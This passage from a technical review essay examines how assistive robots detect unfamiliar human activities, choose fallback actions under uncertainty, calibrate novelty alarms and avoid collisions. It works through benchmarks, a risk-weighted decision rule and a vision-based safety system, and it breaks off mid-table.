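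A person could also teach a robot an activity by showing it a few times. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (Berti, Pasquale and Natale, 2026) tested recognizers that learn five activities from one or five videos each and must reject everything else. It extends the group's earlier skeleton-based method to ordinary video.

One detector finds the known activity closest to a new video and subtracts that activity's features from the video's features. A small network then predicts from the difference whether the two show the same activity. It learns to do this from many practice tasks built from the training activities. Each task includes five known activities, and sometimes the new video belongs to none of them. The network can therefore learn to recognize mismatches in general, without examples of the activities it will later have to reject.

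With five videos per activity, this raised the AUROC on all five datasets compared with using the highest raw score. The AUROC ranged from 0.989 on UCF101 to 0.766 on videos of competitive diving, where the activities are different kinds of dive. With one video per activity, the AUROC on the diving videos was 0.713. At a fixed threshold, the five-video version correctly accepted or rejected dives 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

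Berti and colleagues also tried adding a learned "none of these" category. On UCF101, it lowered the AUROC from 0.980 to 0.819. They suspect the recognizer memorized the backgrounds of the training videos that showed none of the listed activities.

Across the five datasets, accuracy and novelty detection improved together, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.99. But each correlation is based on only five points, and an easy dataset makes both tasks easier. When two recognizers were compared on the same dataset of videos of two-person interactions, the more accurate one was worse at detecting novelty. It had an accuracy of 95.1% and an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 91.6% and 0.914 for the other. They used different confidence scores, which may explain part of the difference in AUROC.

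### Recognizers that accept any label

*Video-STAR* (2025) defines open-vocabulary recognition as identifying activities that were not in the training data. *Toward Universal Skeleton-Based Action Recognition across Heterogeneous Skeletons and Open Vocabularies* describes a recognizer that does this with skeleton data. It converts movements and written labels into vectors it can compare, so someone could add "squatting" to a robot's list of activities by typing the word.

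That helps only if someone thinks to list squatting in advance, because the recognizer still picks from a finite list. A longer list also contains more activities that resemble each other, and *Video-STAR* reports that current methods typically struggle to tell these apart.

Video-language models, which answer written questions about a video, could in principle reply that no label fits, but some prompts rule this out. *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to choose an action even if it is uncertain and forbids "null" and "none" as answers. *VideoNet* (2026) uses a multiple-choice prompt that lists four actions and accepts only a letter as the answer. These prompts suit tests in which the right answer is always present, but using them on a robot would turn the model into a closed-set recognizer.

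*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested what happens when the correct answer is missing. Researchers took questions about videos, removed the right option and left everything else unchanged. They then tried three versions of the task:

- The list included "None of the above".
- The model could answer freely, and the instructions allowed it to reply that no option was correct.
- The model got the standard question, with no hint that anything was missing.

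When the correct answer was missing, the models overwhelmingly chose plausible wrong options. Their limited ability to detect that it was missing depended largely on a warning that this could happen. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to run the same kind of test on the robot's own list to find out.

The prompt should at least allow for the correct activity not being among the options. One prompt in *VideoTED* (2026) says this may happen and instructs the model to return −1 if no option fits or if it can't make out the necessary details. It also instructs the model to check details such as direction, contact and whether the person is only pretending. Another option is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each activity, a format that *VideoNet* also uses, and treat the scene as novel if every answer is no. The robot would still miss an unfamiliar activity such as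 a squat if the model answered yes to "Is this person falling?"

A developer could also drop the list and ask the model what the person is doing. A good model might well answer "squatting". That description would be correct, but the robot would have no planned response to it unless its software could connect the new word to a suitable action.

### Why results differ between benchmarks

The choice of novel activities probably explains much of the difference between Boyer and colleagues' AUROC of 0.98 and Hi-OSCAR's average of 0.66. Boyer and colleagues recorded four further exercises in which people tensed a muscle without moving, but excluded them because they were too often confused with everyday activities in early tests. In the older datasets, they generally kept easily confused activities, such as jogging and running, together as known activities. For Hi-OSCAR, McCarthy and colleagues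 treated each activity in turn as novel, so the detector had to recognize running as novel when walking was known. A test that removes easily confused pairs of known and novel activities can't show how well a detector would recognize a squat as novel if it had been trained on falls.

Novel activities are sometimes easy to detect even when they come from the same dataset as the known ones. Doorenbos and colleagues' detector accepted only 6.5% of novel clips as known when both sets of activities came from UCF101, but 69.0% when both came from EPIC-Kitchens.

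Pretraining may make these tests easier, as it may for image models. Doorenbos and colleagues' video network was pretrained on Kinetics-400, an earlier version of the collection that supplied some of the "novel" activities. Berti and colleagues' stronger recognizer and Bao and colleagues' networks were also pretrained on Kinetics-400.

The opposite problem occurs when the novel data contain known activities. Suppose 30% of a "null" class is walking, which the recognizer was trained on. A perfect detector would give those windows the same scores as other familiar ones, so it would rank them correctly only half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, even though it made no mistakes. Boyer and colleagues left out the null class in MHEALTH for this reason. Bao and colleagues note that a few activities may appear in both their known and unknown collections, but they left any overlap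 in so that others could repeat the test.

Results also depend on how researchers divide people between training and testing. McCarthy and colleagues always tested on people absent from the training data. Boyer and colleagues describe splitting their data into five equal-sized parts but don't mention keeping each person's data together. Their ten-second windows started one second apart, so many familiar test windows may have had a near copy in the training data, while the novel ones had none. That would inflate every detector's score, especially that of nearest-neighbor distance.

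Even with a proper split, results from a few people may not hold for everyone. When kicking was the novel activity, Hi-OSCAR's average AUROC was 0.591, but the standard deviation across repeated tests with different people was 0.304, so the detector must have worked well in some tests and worse than guessing in others. Xing and colleagues' figure of 0.846 for two-handed tasks comes from a single test person and could be quite different for another.

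## Choosing a robot action when the recognizer may not apply

When I_G is low, the robot has reason to distrust its recognizer but must still act. Han and colleagues' decision rule assigns a risk to each available action and picks the one with the lowest risk. As I_G falls, the rule relies less on the recognized activities and more on each action's average risk. A robot using the rule failed much less often than one that trusted its recognizer, but the trial doesn't show how much I_G contributed.

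### The decision rule

Experts first estimate a risk r_ij, from 0 to 100, for taking action i while the person does activity j. Values up to 30 mean that the person would be dissatisfied with the robot, 31 to 60 annoyed or upset, and 61 to 90 interrupted or obstructed. Values from 95 to 100 mean injury or worse. For the following robot, Han and colleagues used these risks:

| Robot action | Falling | Turning | Walking | Average |
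|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay beside the person | 0 | 20 | 50 | 23.3 |
| Move close | 90 | 0 | 20 | 36.7 |
| Stay far away | 95 | 80 | 0 | 58.3 |

According to one sentence in the paper, moving close is the ideal response to a fall, but the matrix gives that action a risk of 90. The sentence is probably a mistake, because the trial's scoring agrees with the matrix. The robot failed if it didn't stop beside a person who needed help.

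For each new observation, the robot estimates the activity proportions θ and computes I_G. It then computes the risk of every action:

risk of action i = I_G × (θ_1 r_i1 + … + θ_K r_iK) + (1 − I_G) × (r_i1 + … + r_iK)/K

The first part weights each risk by how much of the activity the recognizer found. The second part is the plain average from the last column of the matrix, which does not use the recognizer's output.

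Collecting the terms for each activity shows that the rule multiplies r_ij by:

q_j = I_G × θ_j + (1 − I_G)/K

These weights sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The rule mixes the recognizer's output with a uniform distribution over the known activities, then chooses the action with the lowest expected risk, as usual. When I_G is 1, the recognizer's output is unchanged, and when I_G is close to 0, the robot acts as if walking, turning and falling were equally likely.

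In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) use the same kind of mixture in a later robot planner. They predict a person's next movement by combining a model of deliberate behavior with a uniform distribution over 25 possible velocities. Their simulations gave each part a fixed weight of 0.5, whereas I_G changes the weight with every observation. They also point out that the list of possible velocities has to approximate everything a person might realistically do. That is feasible for velocities because human speed is limited, but a similar list would be much harder to make for activities.

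### A person who seems to be walking

Suppose the recognizer gives 0.90 to walking, 0.08 to turning and 0.02 to falling. The risks then depend on I_G as follows:

| I_G | Stay beside | Move close | Stay far away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 46.6 | 19.8 | 8.3 | Stay far away |
| 0.8 | 41.9 | 23.2 | 18.3 | Stay far away |
| 0.5 | 35.0 | 28.2 | 33.3 | Move close |
| 0.2 | 28.0 | 33.3 | 48.3 | Stay beside |
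| 0.0 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 58.3 | Stay beside |

The robot stays far from the person when I_G is above about 0.65, moves close when it is between about 0.33 and 0.65, and stays beside the person when it is below about 0.33.

If the person is falling, the middle choice has a risk of 90, almost as high as the 95 for staying far away. At an I_G of 0.5, the mixed probabilities are 0.62 for walking, 0.21 for turning and 0.18 for falling. Moving close has the lowest average risk, although it is the best response only to turning.

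Many novel activities could fall in this middle range. The average I_G for novel activities was probably between 0.34 and 0.50 on UTK3D, whose videos Han and colleagues described with the same kind of features they used on the robot. If someone slumped against a wall and the recognizer gave the output above, a robot that calculated an I_G in that range would move close but not come alongside. With the constant c set to 2, the robot would also move close to someone walking normally, because a typical walk then has an I_G of only 0.5.

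### Harms that the average leaves out

The risk of staying beside the person is a weighted average of 0, 20 and 50, so it can never exceed 50. Suppose the person is swinging a sledgehammer, which is not on the list. An expert might give staying beside them a risk of 95, because it could injure someone or damage the robot, but the rule has no column for that harm. A perfect detector would set I_G to nearly 0, and the robot would stay beside the person.

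The average also depends on how finely the developers divide the known activities. If they replace "walking" with slow, normal and fast walking, each with the same risks as before, the average risks become 34 for staying beside the person, 30 for moving close and 35 for staying far away. In a completely unfamiliar scene, the robot would now move close instead of staying beside the person. With five kinds of walking, it would stay far away. The developers could avoid this by replacing the uniform distribution with estimates of how often each activity occurs, or by choosing the fallback action directly.

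The risk scale matters even in familiar scenes. If I_G is 1 and the recognizer is undecided only between walking and falling, the robot stays far away until the probability of a fall reaches about 34%. That is a high threshold for approaching someone who may be on the floor. It is high because the scale rates leaving a fallen person alone (95) as less than twice as risky as staying beside a walker (50). If both high risks for a fallen person were ten times larger, the robot would come alongside at 5%.

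People may not judge such risks by their average outcome. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, cite behavioral evidence that people give rare bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone justifies. In preliminary experiments on robots moving among people, they compared a learning method that accounts for this with one that assumes people average over outcomes. The first method recovered the preferences of risk-sensitive users much better. An expert who fills in a risk matrix might therefore expect the robot to be more cautious than averaging would make it.

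### The Turtlebot trial

Han and colleagues tested the rule on a Turtlebot 2, the small wheeled robot from the earlier example. They trained the topic model on 20 color-and-depth recordings of each known activity and compared the rule with the baseline of always acting on the most probable activity. The exhaustive case included only known activities, and the non-exhaustive case added novel movements and wide variations of the known ones.

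| Case | Robot | Failed to assist | Failed to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Most probable activity | 10.5% | 15% |
| Exhaustive | Risk-weighted rule with I_G | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Non-exhaustive | Most probable activity | 45.5% | 60% |
| Non-exhaustive | Risk-weighted rule with I_G | 24.5% | 35.5% |

The rule roughly halved the failures to help in the non-exhaustive case and cut the failures to follow by about two fifths. The robot still failed to help in about a quarter of cases and lost the person in more than a third.

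The baseline lacks both risk weighting and I_G, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Risk weighting alone can change the robot's action. Suppose I_G is 1 and the recognizer assigns probabilities of 0.55 to walking, 0.05 to turning and 0.40 to falling. The baseline robot stays far away because walking is the most probable activity. The risk-weighted robot stays beside the person because that has the lowest risk, at 28.5, compared with 47 for moving close and 42 for staying far away.

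Risk weighting probably explains most of the improvement in the exhaustive case, where I_G should usually have been high. It may also explain much of the improvement with novel movements. Testing a third robot that used the risk matrix with I_G fixed at 1 would have shown how much of each improvement came from risk weighting.

The two failure rates also favor a robot that stays close, because it is ready to help and unlikely to lose the person. The rule makes the robot stay beside the person when I_G is very low. A robot that always did so might have done very well on both measures. The drawback would be annoyance, since the matrix assigns a risk of 50 to staying beside someone who is walking, but the trial reports no rate of unnecessary approaches. The paper also doesn't specify the right response to a squat or a jump.

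Some of the rates don't fit the stated number of trials. Han and colleagues write that people performed each activity 40 times. A rate based on 40 trials must be a multiple of 2.5%, which rules out 0.5%, 5.5%, 10.5%, 24.5%, 35.5% and 45.5%. Pooling the three known activities gives 120 trials, which doesn't fit these rates either. All eight rates would fit 200 trials, or five rounds of 40, but Han and colleagues don't mention repeating the trials for the robot.

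How much confidence the results deserve depends on the number of trials. If the trials were independent and each rate came from 200 of them, the 95% interval for the drop in failures to assist with novel movements would run from about 12 to 30 percentage points. With 40 trials per rate, it would run from about 1 to 41 points. The rule probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Preparing for the worst case

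Instead of averaging, a robot could choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the risk matrix, the worst outcomes are 50 for staying beside the person, 90 for moving close and 95 for staying far away, so the robot would stay beside the person. Dividing walking into several kinds wouldn't change this choice, because duplicate columns don't change an action's maximum risk. But the robot would make the same choice in every scene, including an ordinary walk. A developer could use the worst-case rule only when I_G is below a threshold.

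*Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) applies worst-case planning to robots that move near people. The robot plans as if the person will respond with whatever movement is worst for the robot's objectives, within limits that the designer sets. Without limits, the robot could become overly cautious by preparing for movements no one would make. In a user study with a drone, participants reported feeling safer with this method than with the alternatives. Because the limits apply to the person's movement, the robot doesn't have to identify the activity and could still avoid colliding with someone doing something new, although the method would not detect whether that person needs help.

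*RCSP* (2026), a method for navigation among moving obstacles, simulates many possible futures and averages the risk over only the worst fraction of them, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). If the robot considered only the single worst future, one extreme simulation could make it brake or take a long detour even when most futures were safe.

In the example with an I_G of 0.5, averaging over the worst 20% of the probability gives risks of 50 for staying beside the person, 82 for moving close and 93 for staying far away. The robot therefore stays there, whereas the ordinary average made it move close. The same setting also affects the robot's choice in familiar scenes. With an I_G of 1, the robot would move close to the apparent walker, although staying far away has the lowest average risk. The 20% share therefore needs tuning on ordinary activities as well as novel ones.

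### Stopping, slowing down and backing away

Stopping is not always a safe fallback. Cutting power can make a robot drop its load, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), and can make a humanoid robot fall. A humanoid therefore needs a controller that brings it to a stable standing position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated such stops from many moments in a task in which a robot picks up an object, carries it and puts it down. When they sampled moments evenly, roughly 28% to 35% of the stops ended in a fall or collision. Stops were most dangerous while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, typically because its upper body hit something as it returned to the standing pose.

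A small wheeled robot can stop more easily, but stopping does nothing for a person who has fallen, and it can be a poor choice even when nobody needs help. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) compared four responses to a dangerous command in simulation. The command would bring an object in the robot's grip close to both terminals of a battery, which could cause a short circuit. Holding still lowered the task completion rate by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with moving away, without making the hazard rarer. Two methods that changed the original command as little as possible left more hazards than moving away.

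Cao and colleagues also compared three rules for deciding when to intervene. After they tuned each rule's safety margin, the rules gave almost the same tradeoff between completing tasks and avoiding hazards, so the choice of response mattered more than the choice of rule. A co-robot's developer might likewise gain more from a better fallback action than from a slightly better novelty score. This evidence is indirect, because the simulation involved no people and the robot had exact measurements of its surroundings.

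Slowing down makes a robot's work take longer. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) measured this delay with a robot arm that packed boxes beside a person and slowed down as the person came closer. When the arm used one of three simple methods to choose the next box, it averaged only 54% to 60% of its normal speed. The researchers then trained a network to predict which choice would slow the arm least. In the first version of the task, using these predictions raised the average speed to 74% of normal and cut the time per box to 18.6 seconds, compared with 24.7 seconds for random choices. A robot that doesn't recognize what a person is doing could similarly switch to work farther from that person, if it has any.

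Some robots try several responses in order. The robot in *InFeR* (2025), which navigates by camera, backs up along its route or turns away when the view is unfamiliar, and stops to ask for help only after repeated attempts have failed. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that first stops safely, then backs up, then searches for a new plan, and finally calls a human operator. Leaving human help until last makes sense when an obstacle blocks the way, but if the unfamiliar scene may be a person collapsing, the robot should call for help much sooner.

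The right response also depends on why the recognizer may not apply. In *PROOF* (2026), a legged robot that can't rely on its camera switches to a gait that uses only its sense of its own body. This keeps the robot upright but provides no information about what a nearby person is doing. After a camera fault, a co-robot could use the same approach to move safely to a stopping place while it calls someone.

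### Asking the person

A question can resolve an uncertainty that no combination of risks can, but it interrupts someone. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, treat the decision as a comparison of costs. Their simulated robot has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, no useful answer 15% of the time and a wrong answer 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

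acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Asking has the lower expected loss when p is below about 0.59. If asking carries a loss of 1, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if it carries a loss of 10, asking is never worthwhile.

A co-robot's developer could estimate p from scenes with similar values of I_G. If half the scenes in a low range of I_G are novel and the recognizer is right about 90% of the others, p is 0.45, and with the costs above the robot should ask. If only 20% are novel, p is 0.72 and the robot should act. The real costs would differ, because a wrong response to a fall is much worse than a failed repair.

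Pathak and Krishna also tested whether six vision-language models could make this decision themselves. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether their diagnoses were correct. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, the models chose "cannot be determined" 78–100% of the time when it was the last option listed, but 0–6% of the time when it was the first. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and stated costs instead. The models had 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

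Adding "ask" to the 2016 risk matrix would not work well on its own. Suppose asking has a risk of 25 whatever the person is doing. In the example of the apparent walker, the robot would ask when I_G is between about 0.07 and 0.67. Below 0.07, where the scene is least familiar, it would stay beside the person without asking, because staying has an average risk of only 23.3. A separate rule to ask whenever I_G is low would avoid this.

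A robot that asks for help whenever a situation is novel may still ask too many questions. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that requests help when a situation is novel or the robot is likely to fail. It sets the thresholds for novelty and risk of failure based on how much human attention is available. A co-robot probably should ask about an unfamiliar movement beside a hot stove, but it may not need to ask about an unfamiliar dance across the room.

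It also matters whether the person can help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to ask when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person's help was likely to be useful. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors, while they also checked the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions:

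| | No requests | Fixed thresholds | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot that made fewer requests explored more, and its supervisors reported a lower workload. Even requests at fixed thresholds were easier on supervisors than no requests, because they didn't have to watch the robot constantly. These people were supervising from a distance, though. A co-robot would often have to question the person it doesn't understand, and someone who has collapsed may not reply, so the robot should treat silence as a reason to call for help.

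### Saving the scene for later

Storing a recording can prevent the same problem next time, though it doesn't solve the immediate one. In the last step of the ladder in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, the robot calls the operator and saves its recent observations for later training. AlShami and colleagues describe open-world recognition, which goes beyond open-set recognition because the system must also label and learn the unknown activities. They found that the vast majority of activity recognizers had never been tested on either task.

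Xing and colleagues' system gives each cluster of unfamiliar movements a provisional class number, but a robot can't choose an action from that number alone. If "class 4" turns out to be squatting, someone still has to estimate the risk of each robot action during a squat and add those values to the matrix. The new column also changes the averages that the 2016 rule uses in unfamiliar scenes, so the developer should check what the robot would now do when I_G is low.

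## Running a detector continuously beside a person

A detector that runs all day has to turn every novelty score into a decision, and if unfamiliar scenes are rare, most of its alarms will be false. Calibration can limit how often familiar scenes set off an alarm, but only while those scenes resemble the calibration data. A robot can avoid collisions without recognizing the activity by predicting where the person could be and making sure it can stop in time. This slows the robot's work and doesn't show whether the person needs help.

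### From a score to an alarm

The developer sets the threshold using clips that show known activities but were not used in training. Suppose there are 199 such clips and the robot should accept 95% of familiar scenes. The developer takes the 190th smallest of the 199 novelty scores as the threshold. Any later clip with a higher score triggers an alarm.

This choice of rank comes from conformal calibration. For n calibration clips and a false-alarm rate of ε, the threshold is the score at this rank, counting from the smallest and rounding up:

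rank = (1 − ε) × (n + 1)

This works because the score of a new familiar clip, if the clip is no different in kind from the other 199, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when ranked with theirs. The score stays at or below the threshold if it takes one of the lowest 190 places, which has a probability of 190/200, or 95%. The same reasoning applies to any method of scoring novelty, including a poor one.

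Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration clips, and guaranteeing 0.01% requires at least 9,999. The 95% acceptance rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. With any one set of 199 clips, the true rate typically differs from 95% by one or two percentage points.

Conformal calibration guarantees nothing about novel activities. If squats get the same scores as falls, the robot accepts 95% of squats too.

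### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee requires the new clip and the calibration clips to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. A novel activity breaks this condition, but a change in setting can also break it when the activity is familiar. If the developer calibrates the detector in a bright room and the robot works in a dim one, most scores may rise, and 20% of familiar clips might exceed a threshold that only 5% exceeded in the bright room.

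A new person can have the same effect. If all 199 clips show one person walking, turning and falling, the developer can estimate how much that person's scores vary, but not how much people differ from one another. Cutting the recording into more clips doesn't help. For a guarantee that covers strangers, the developer could record 19 people, pick one clip of each at random, and use the highest of the 19 scores as the threshold. A random clip of a twentieth person, recruited and recorded in the same way, would then have at least a 95% chance of being accepted.

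### Most alarms are false when novelty is rare

Suppose a robot processes 10,000 clips, of which 1% show a novel activity. Its detector accepts 95% of familiar clips and catches 60% of novel ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel clips | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Familiar clips | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 60 of the 555 alarms, or about 11%, are real. If each clip lasts three seconds, the 10,000 clips cover a little over eight hours, and an alarm goes off every 54 seconds on average. In the dim room, where 20% of familiar clips exceed the threshold, there would be 1,980 false alarms instead of 495.

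In a place where 20% of clips are novel, the same detector would give 1,200 true alarms and 400 false ones, so 75% of its alarms would be real. With 1% novel clips, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% for even half of the alarms to be real, and the detector would usually catch fewer novel clips at such a strict threshold.

Whether 495 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the robot does after each one. The person may tolerate it slowing down briefly, but would probably switch it off if it asked "Are you all right?" about once a minute.

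### Smoothing over time

One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. Suppose the robot responds only if at least two of the last three clips exceed the threshold, and that errors in different clips are independent. The chance of a false alarm from three familiar clips is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The same calculation for three novel clips gives a detection rate of about 65%, so the rule catches more novel activities than the single-clip detector and raises fewer false alarms. Requiring all three clips to exceed the threshold would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%, but it would catch only 22% of novel activities.

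Real errors are rarely independent. If someone's bulky coat raises the score of one clip, it will probably raise the next two as well. If all three clips were always right or wrong together, smoothing would leave the rates at 5% and 60% and only add delay. Smoothing can also hide short events. A squat that fills a single clip can trigger the two-of-three rule only if a neighboring familiar clip also exceeds the threshold.

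With three-second clips that don't overlap, the rule needs at least six seconds of novel activity, and a fall is over by then. Overlapping clips allow more frequent decisions, but they share much of their data, so they are more likely to repeat the same error.

The robot could slow down after one high score and ask a question only after two. This would separate detecting a change from judging how serious it is. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the abilities a deployed system needs, along with switching to a fallback when necessary.

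### A system that predicts where the person could be

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, combined novelty detection with a separate way of preventing collisions. Their system never names the person's activity. It works as follows:

1. **Pose estimation.** Two cameras film the person 25 times a second. A neural network locates 13 body joints in each image and estimates the uncertainty of each position. Software then combines the two views into joint positions in space.
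2. **Motion prediction.** A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds. It also estimates the uncertainty of each predicted position.
3. **Conformal regions.** The software draws a sphere around each predicted joint position, large enough to contain the true position with 99.99% probability if the calibration conditions hold.
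4. **Monitoring.** Two monitors, one for each network, compute the gradient-based sketched Lanczos score and flag unfamiliar images or movements.
5. **Reuse of earlier predictions.** If the image monitor rejects a frame, the software replaces that frame's pose with the one it had already predicted.
6. **Stopping.** A program called SARA shield checks each planned robot movement. It lets the robot take the next step only if the robot could then stop without entering any space that the person might occupy in the meantime.

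The spheres are sized by the same kind of calibration as an alarm threshold. For each joint and each future time, Thumm and colleagues divide the prediction error by the network's estimated uncertainty, then find the multiple α of that uncertainty that covers the error in 99.99% of calibration cases. If α is 5 and the estimated uncertainty is 2 cm, the sphere has a radius of 10 cm. If furniture hides the arm and the uncertainty rises to 6 cm, the radius grows to 30 cm.

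SARA shield joins neighboring spheres into capsules that enclose whole body parts. Each movement it checks consists of one step of the robot's task followed by a complete stop. If the check fails, the robot continues with the last movement that passed, so it always has a checked stop available. If stopping takes longer than the 0.4 seconds of prediction, the last spheres keep growing at 2 meters per second, the speed that the safety standard ISO 13855 assumes for people.

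### Why one rejected frame matters for two seconds

Each motion prediction needs 50 poses, so one rejected image would spoil every prediction for the next two seconds. If the image monitor rejected 5% of frames independently, the share of predictions with at least one rejected frame would be:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.923

Thumm and colleagues fill gaps with earlier predictions because the system would otherwise lack a valid prediction 92.3% of the time, even if nothing unusual happened. To prevent the software from relying on its own predictions indefinitely, it accepts a new motion prediction only if the last three poses came from accepted images and the motion monitor accepts the movement. Otherwise, it uses what remains of the previous prediction, which runs out after 0.4 seconds.

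The paper tests this on Human3.6M, a dataset of filmed and motion-tracked people. Requiring three valid frames instead of 50 reduced the share of invalid inputs from 16.6% to 12.6%, a relative fall of 24%. The share of valid motion predictions rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, while the average error in joint position grew by only 1.9%, to 55 mm. The 24% figure comes from these recordings, although the paper's introduction describes it as a reduction in interruptions during real-world operation.

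The monitors in this test were set to reject about 10% of inputs. If rejections at that rate had been independent, 99.5% of the 50-frame inputs would have been invalid, but only 16.6% were invalid without the reuse method. So the rejected frames must have come mostly in runs, perhaps because a difficult pose or viewpoint lasted for many frames. The stored prediction lasts only ten frames, so reuse helps less with long runs.

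Thumm and colleagues calibrated the spheres on fresh predictions, so the conformal guarantee doesn't cover reused ones. They argue that a reused prediction is still more likely to resemble the calibration data than a prediction made from an unfamiliar image is.

### What the monitors detected and what they cost

The image monitor distinguished images of tiger poses from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.998, and the motion monitor distinguished sequences with shuffled frames from normal movement with an AUROC of 0.986. Both tests are much easier than detecting a squat, because a tiger looks nothing like a person in a laboratory and shuffled frames make the body jump between positions in ways that no person could. As described earlier, the sketched Lanczos score did much worse on image classes left out of training.

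The two monitors took 45.5 of the 65.9 milliseconds (69%) that the whole calculation needed on a fast graphics card. A new image arrives every 40 milliseconds, so software that finished one frame before starting the next would fall behind. Running the steps in parallel might let it keep up, but each prediction would still be about 66 milliseconds old when it was ready. A person moving at 2 meters per second covers 13 cm in that time. Thumm and colleagues leave real-time guarantees to future work.

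The monitors also contributed almost nothing to the main safety result. In 436 of the test predictions, at least one joint ended up outside its sphere. Removing the inputs that the monitors flagged eliminated only two of these failures.

One explanation is that the monitors flagged very little in this test. If they had removed 10% of the predictions but only two failures, the failure rate among the rest would have risen from 1.30% to about 1.44%, but it stayed at 1.30%. The test recordings came from the same dataset as the training recordings, so they may have contained few unfamiliar images or movements. Thumm and colleagues suggest that filtering could be crucial in other settings, which is possible but untested here.

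Another explanation, which would apply in any setting, is that the motion monitor scores the past two seconds of movement, while a prediction fails because of what the person does next. If someone stands normally for two seconds and then lunges for a falling cup, the input is familiar, so the monitor flags nothing, but the prediction is wrong. A robot therefore can't take a low novelty score as evidence that its prediction of the person's next movement is reliable.

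Calibration made far more difference than filtering. When the researchers skipped calibration and used the network's own uncertainty estimates, their simulation produced 24,722 contacts between robot and person. With calibrated spheres it produced four, whether or not they filtered the inputs.

### The bound on dangerous failures

A failed prediction is dangerous only if the person is near the robot at the wrong moment. Thumm and colleagues therefore estimated the rate of dangerous failures in three parts:

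dangerous failures per hour = checks per hour × probability that a prediction fails × probability of contact if it fails

SARA shield makes a check every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 an hour, and the prediction failed in about 1.3% of checks. To estimate how often a failed prediction leads to a dangerous contact, the researchers replayed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot that was picking up and placing objects. Four of 2.65 × 10^11 placements led to a contact that the shield had not prevented. Multiplying the number of checks per hour by the prediction failure rate and this fraction gives about 1.8 × 10^−7 dangerous failures per hour.

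Four contacts are too few for a precise estimate of the dangerous failure rate, so Thumm and colleagues calculated an upper bound with 99.999% confidence. The bound was 9.5 × 10^−7 failures per hour, or one in about 120 years of continuous operation. Without filtering, it was practically the same, at 9.48 × 10^−7.

The bound applies only under the conditions of the simulation, in which one person was always within 10 meters of the robot but was in its path for 2.3 minutes per hour. A co-robot that hands tools to someone would share its space with that person for much longer. If the bound rises in proportion to the time a person spends in the robot's path, 2.5 minutes per hour is enough to raise it above 10^−6, the limit the researchers set out to meet.

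All the test movements also came from one person. The statistical method accounts for the overlap between successive predictions, but it can't show how much the failure rate varies between people. The researchers calibrated the spheres on a different person's recordings, and joints fell outside them 0.016% of the time instead of the intended 0.01%, which hints that the rate does vary.

The researchers removed test data in which any body part moved faster than 2 meters per second, because ISO 13855 assumes that people don't move that fast. A freely falling object reaches that speed after dropping about 20 cm, so the test may have excluded the kind of movement that occurs in some real falls.

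Thumm and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot arm, using a single camera that records color and depth. In every test, the arm stopped before the person could reach it, but the paper doesn't give the number of tests.

### Protection that needs no activity label

The simplest protection is to stop the robot whenever a sensor detects anything in a zone around it, whether that is a person squatting, a person dancing or a trolley. A less restrictive method tracks the person's body and assumes that any part could move toward the robot at 2 meters per second. If the robot needs 0.07 seconds to process an image and 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand can travel 74 cm in that time. The robot therefore has to begin stopping while the distance to the hand is at least 74 cm plus the distance the robot itself covers before it stops. A slower robot usually stops sooner, so it can work closer to the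 person.

This protection works equally well for known and novel activities because it depends on position and speed. But the robot loses working time, as with the box-packing arm described earlier.

Thumm and colleagues' learned predictions reduce the space that the robot has to avoid, but with a weaker safety bound:

| Method | Median volume to avoid | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
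|---|---|---|---|
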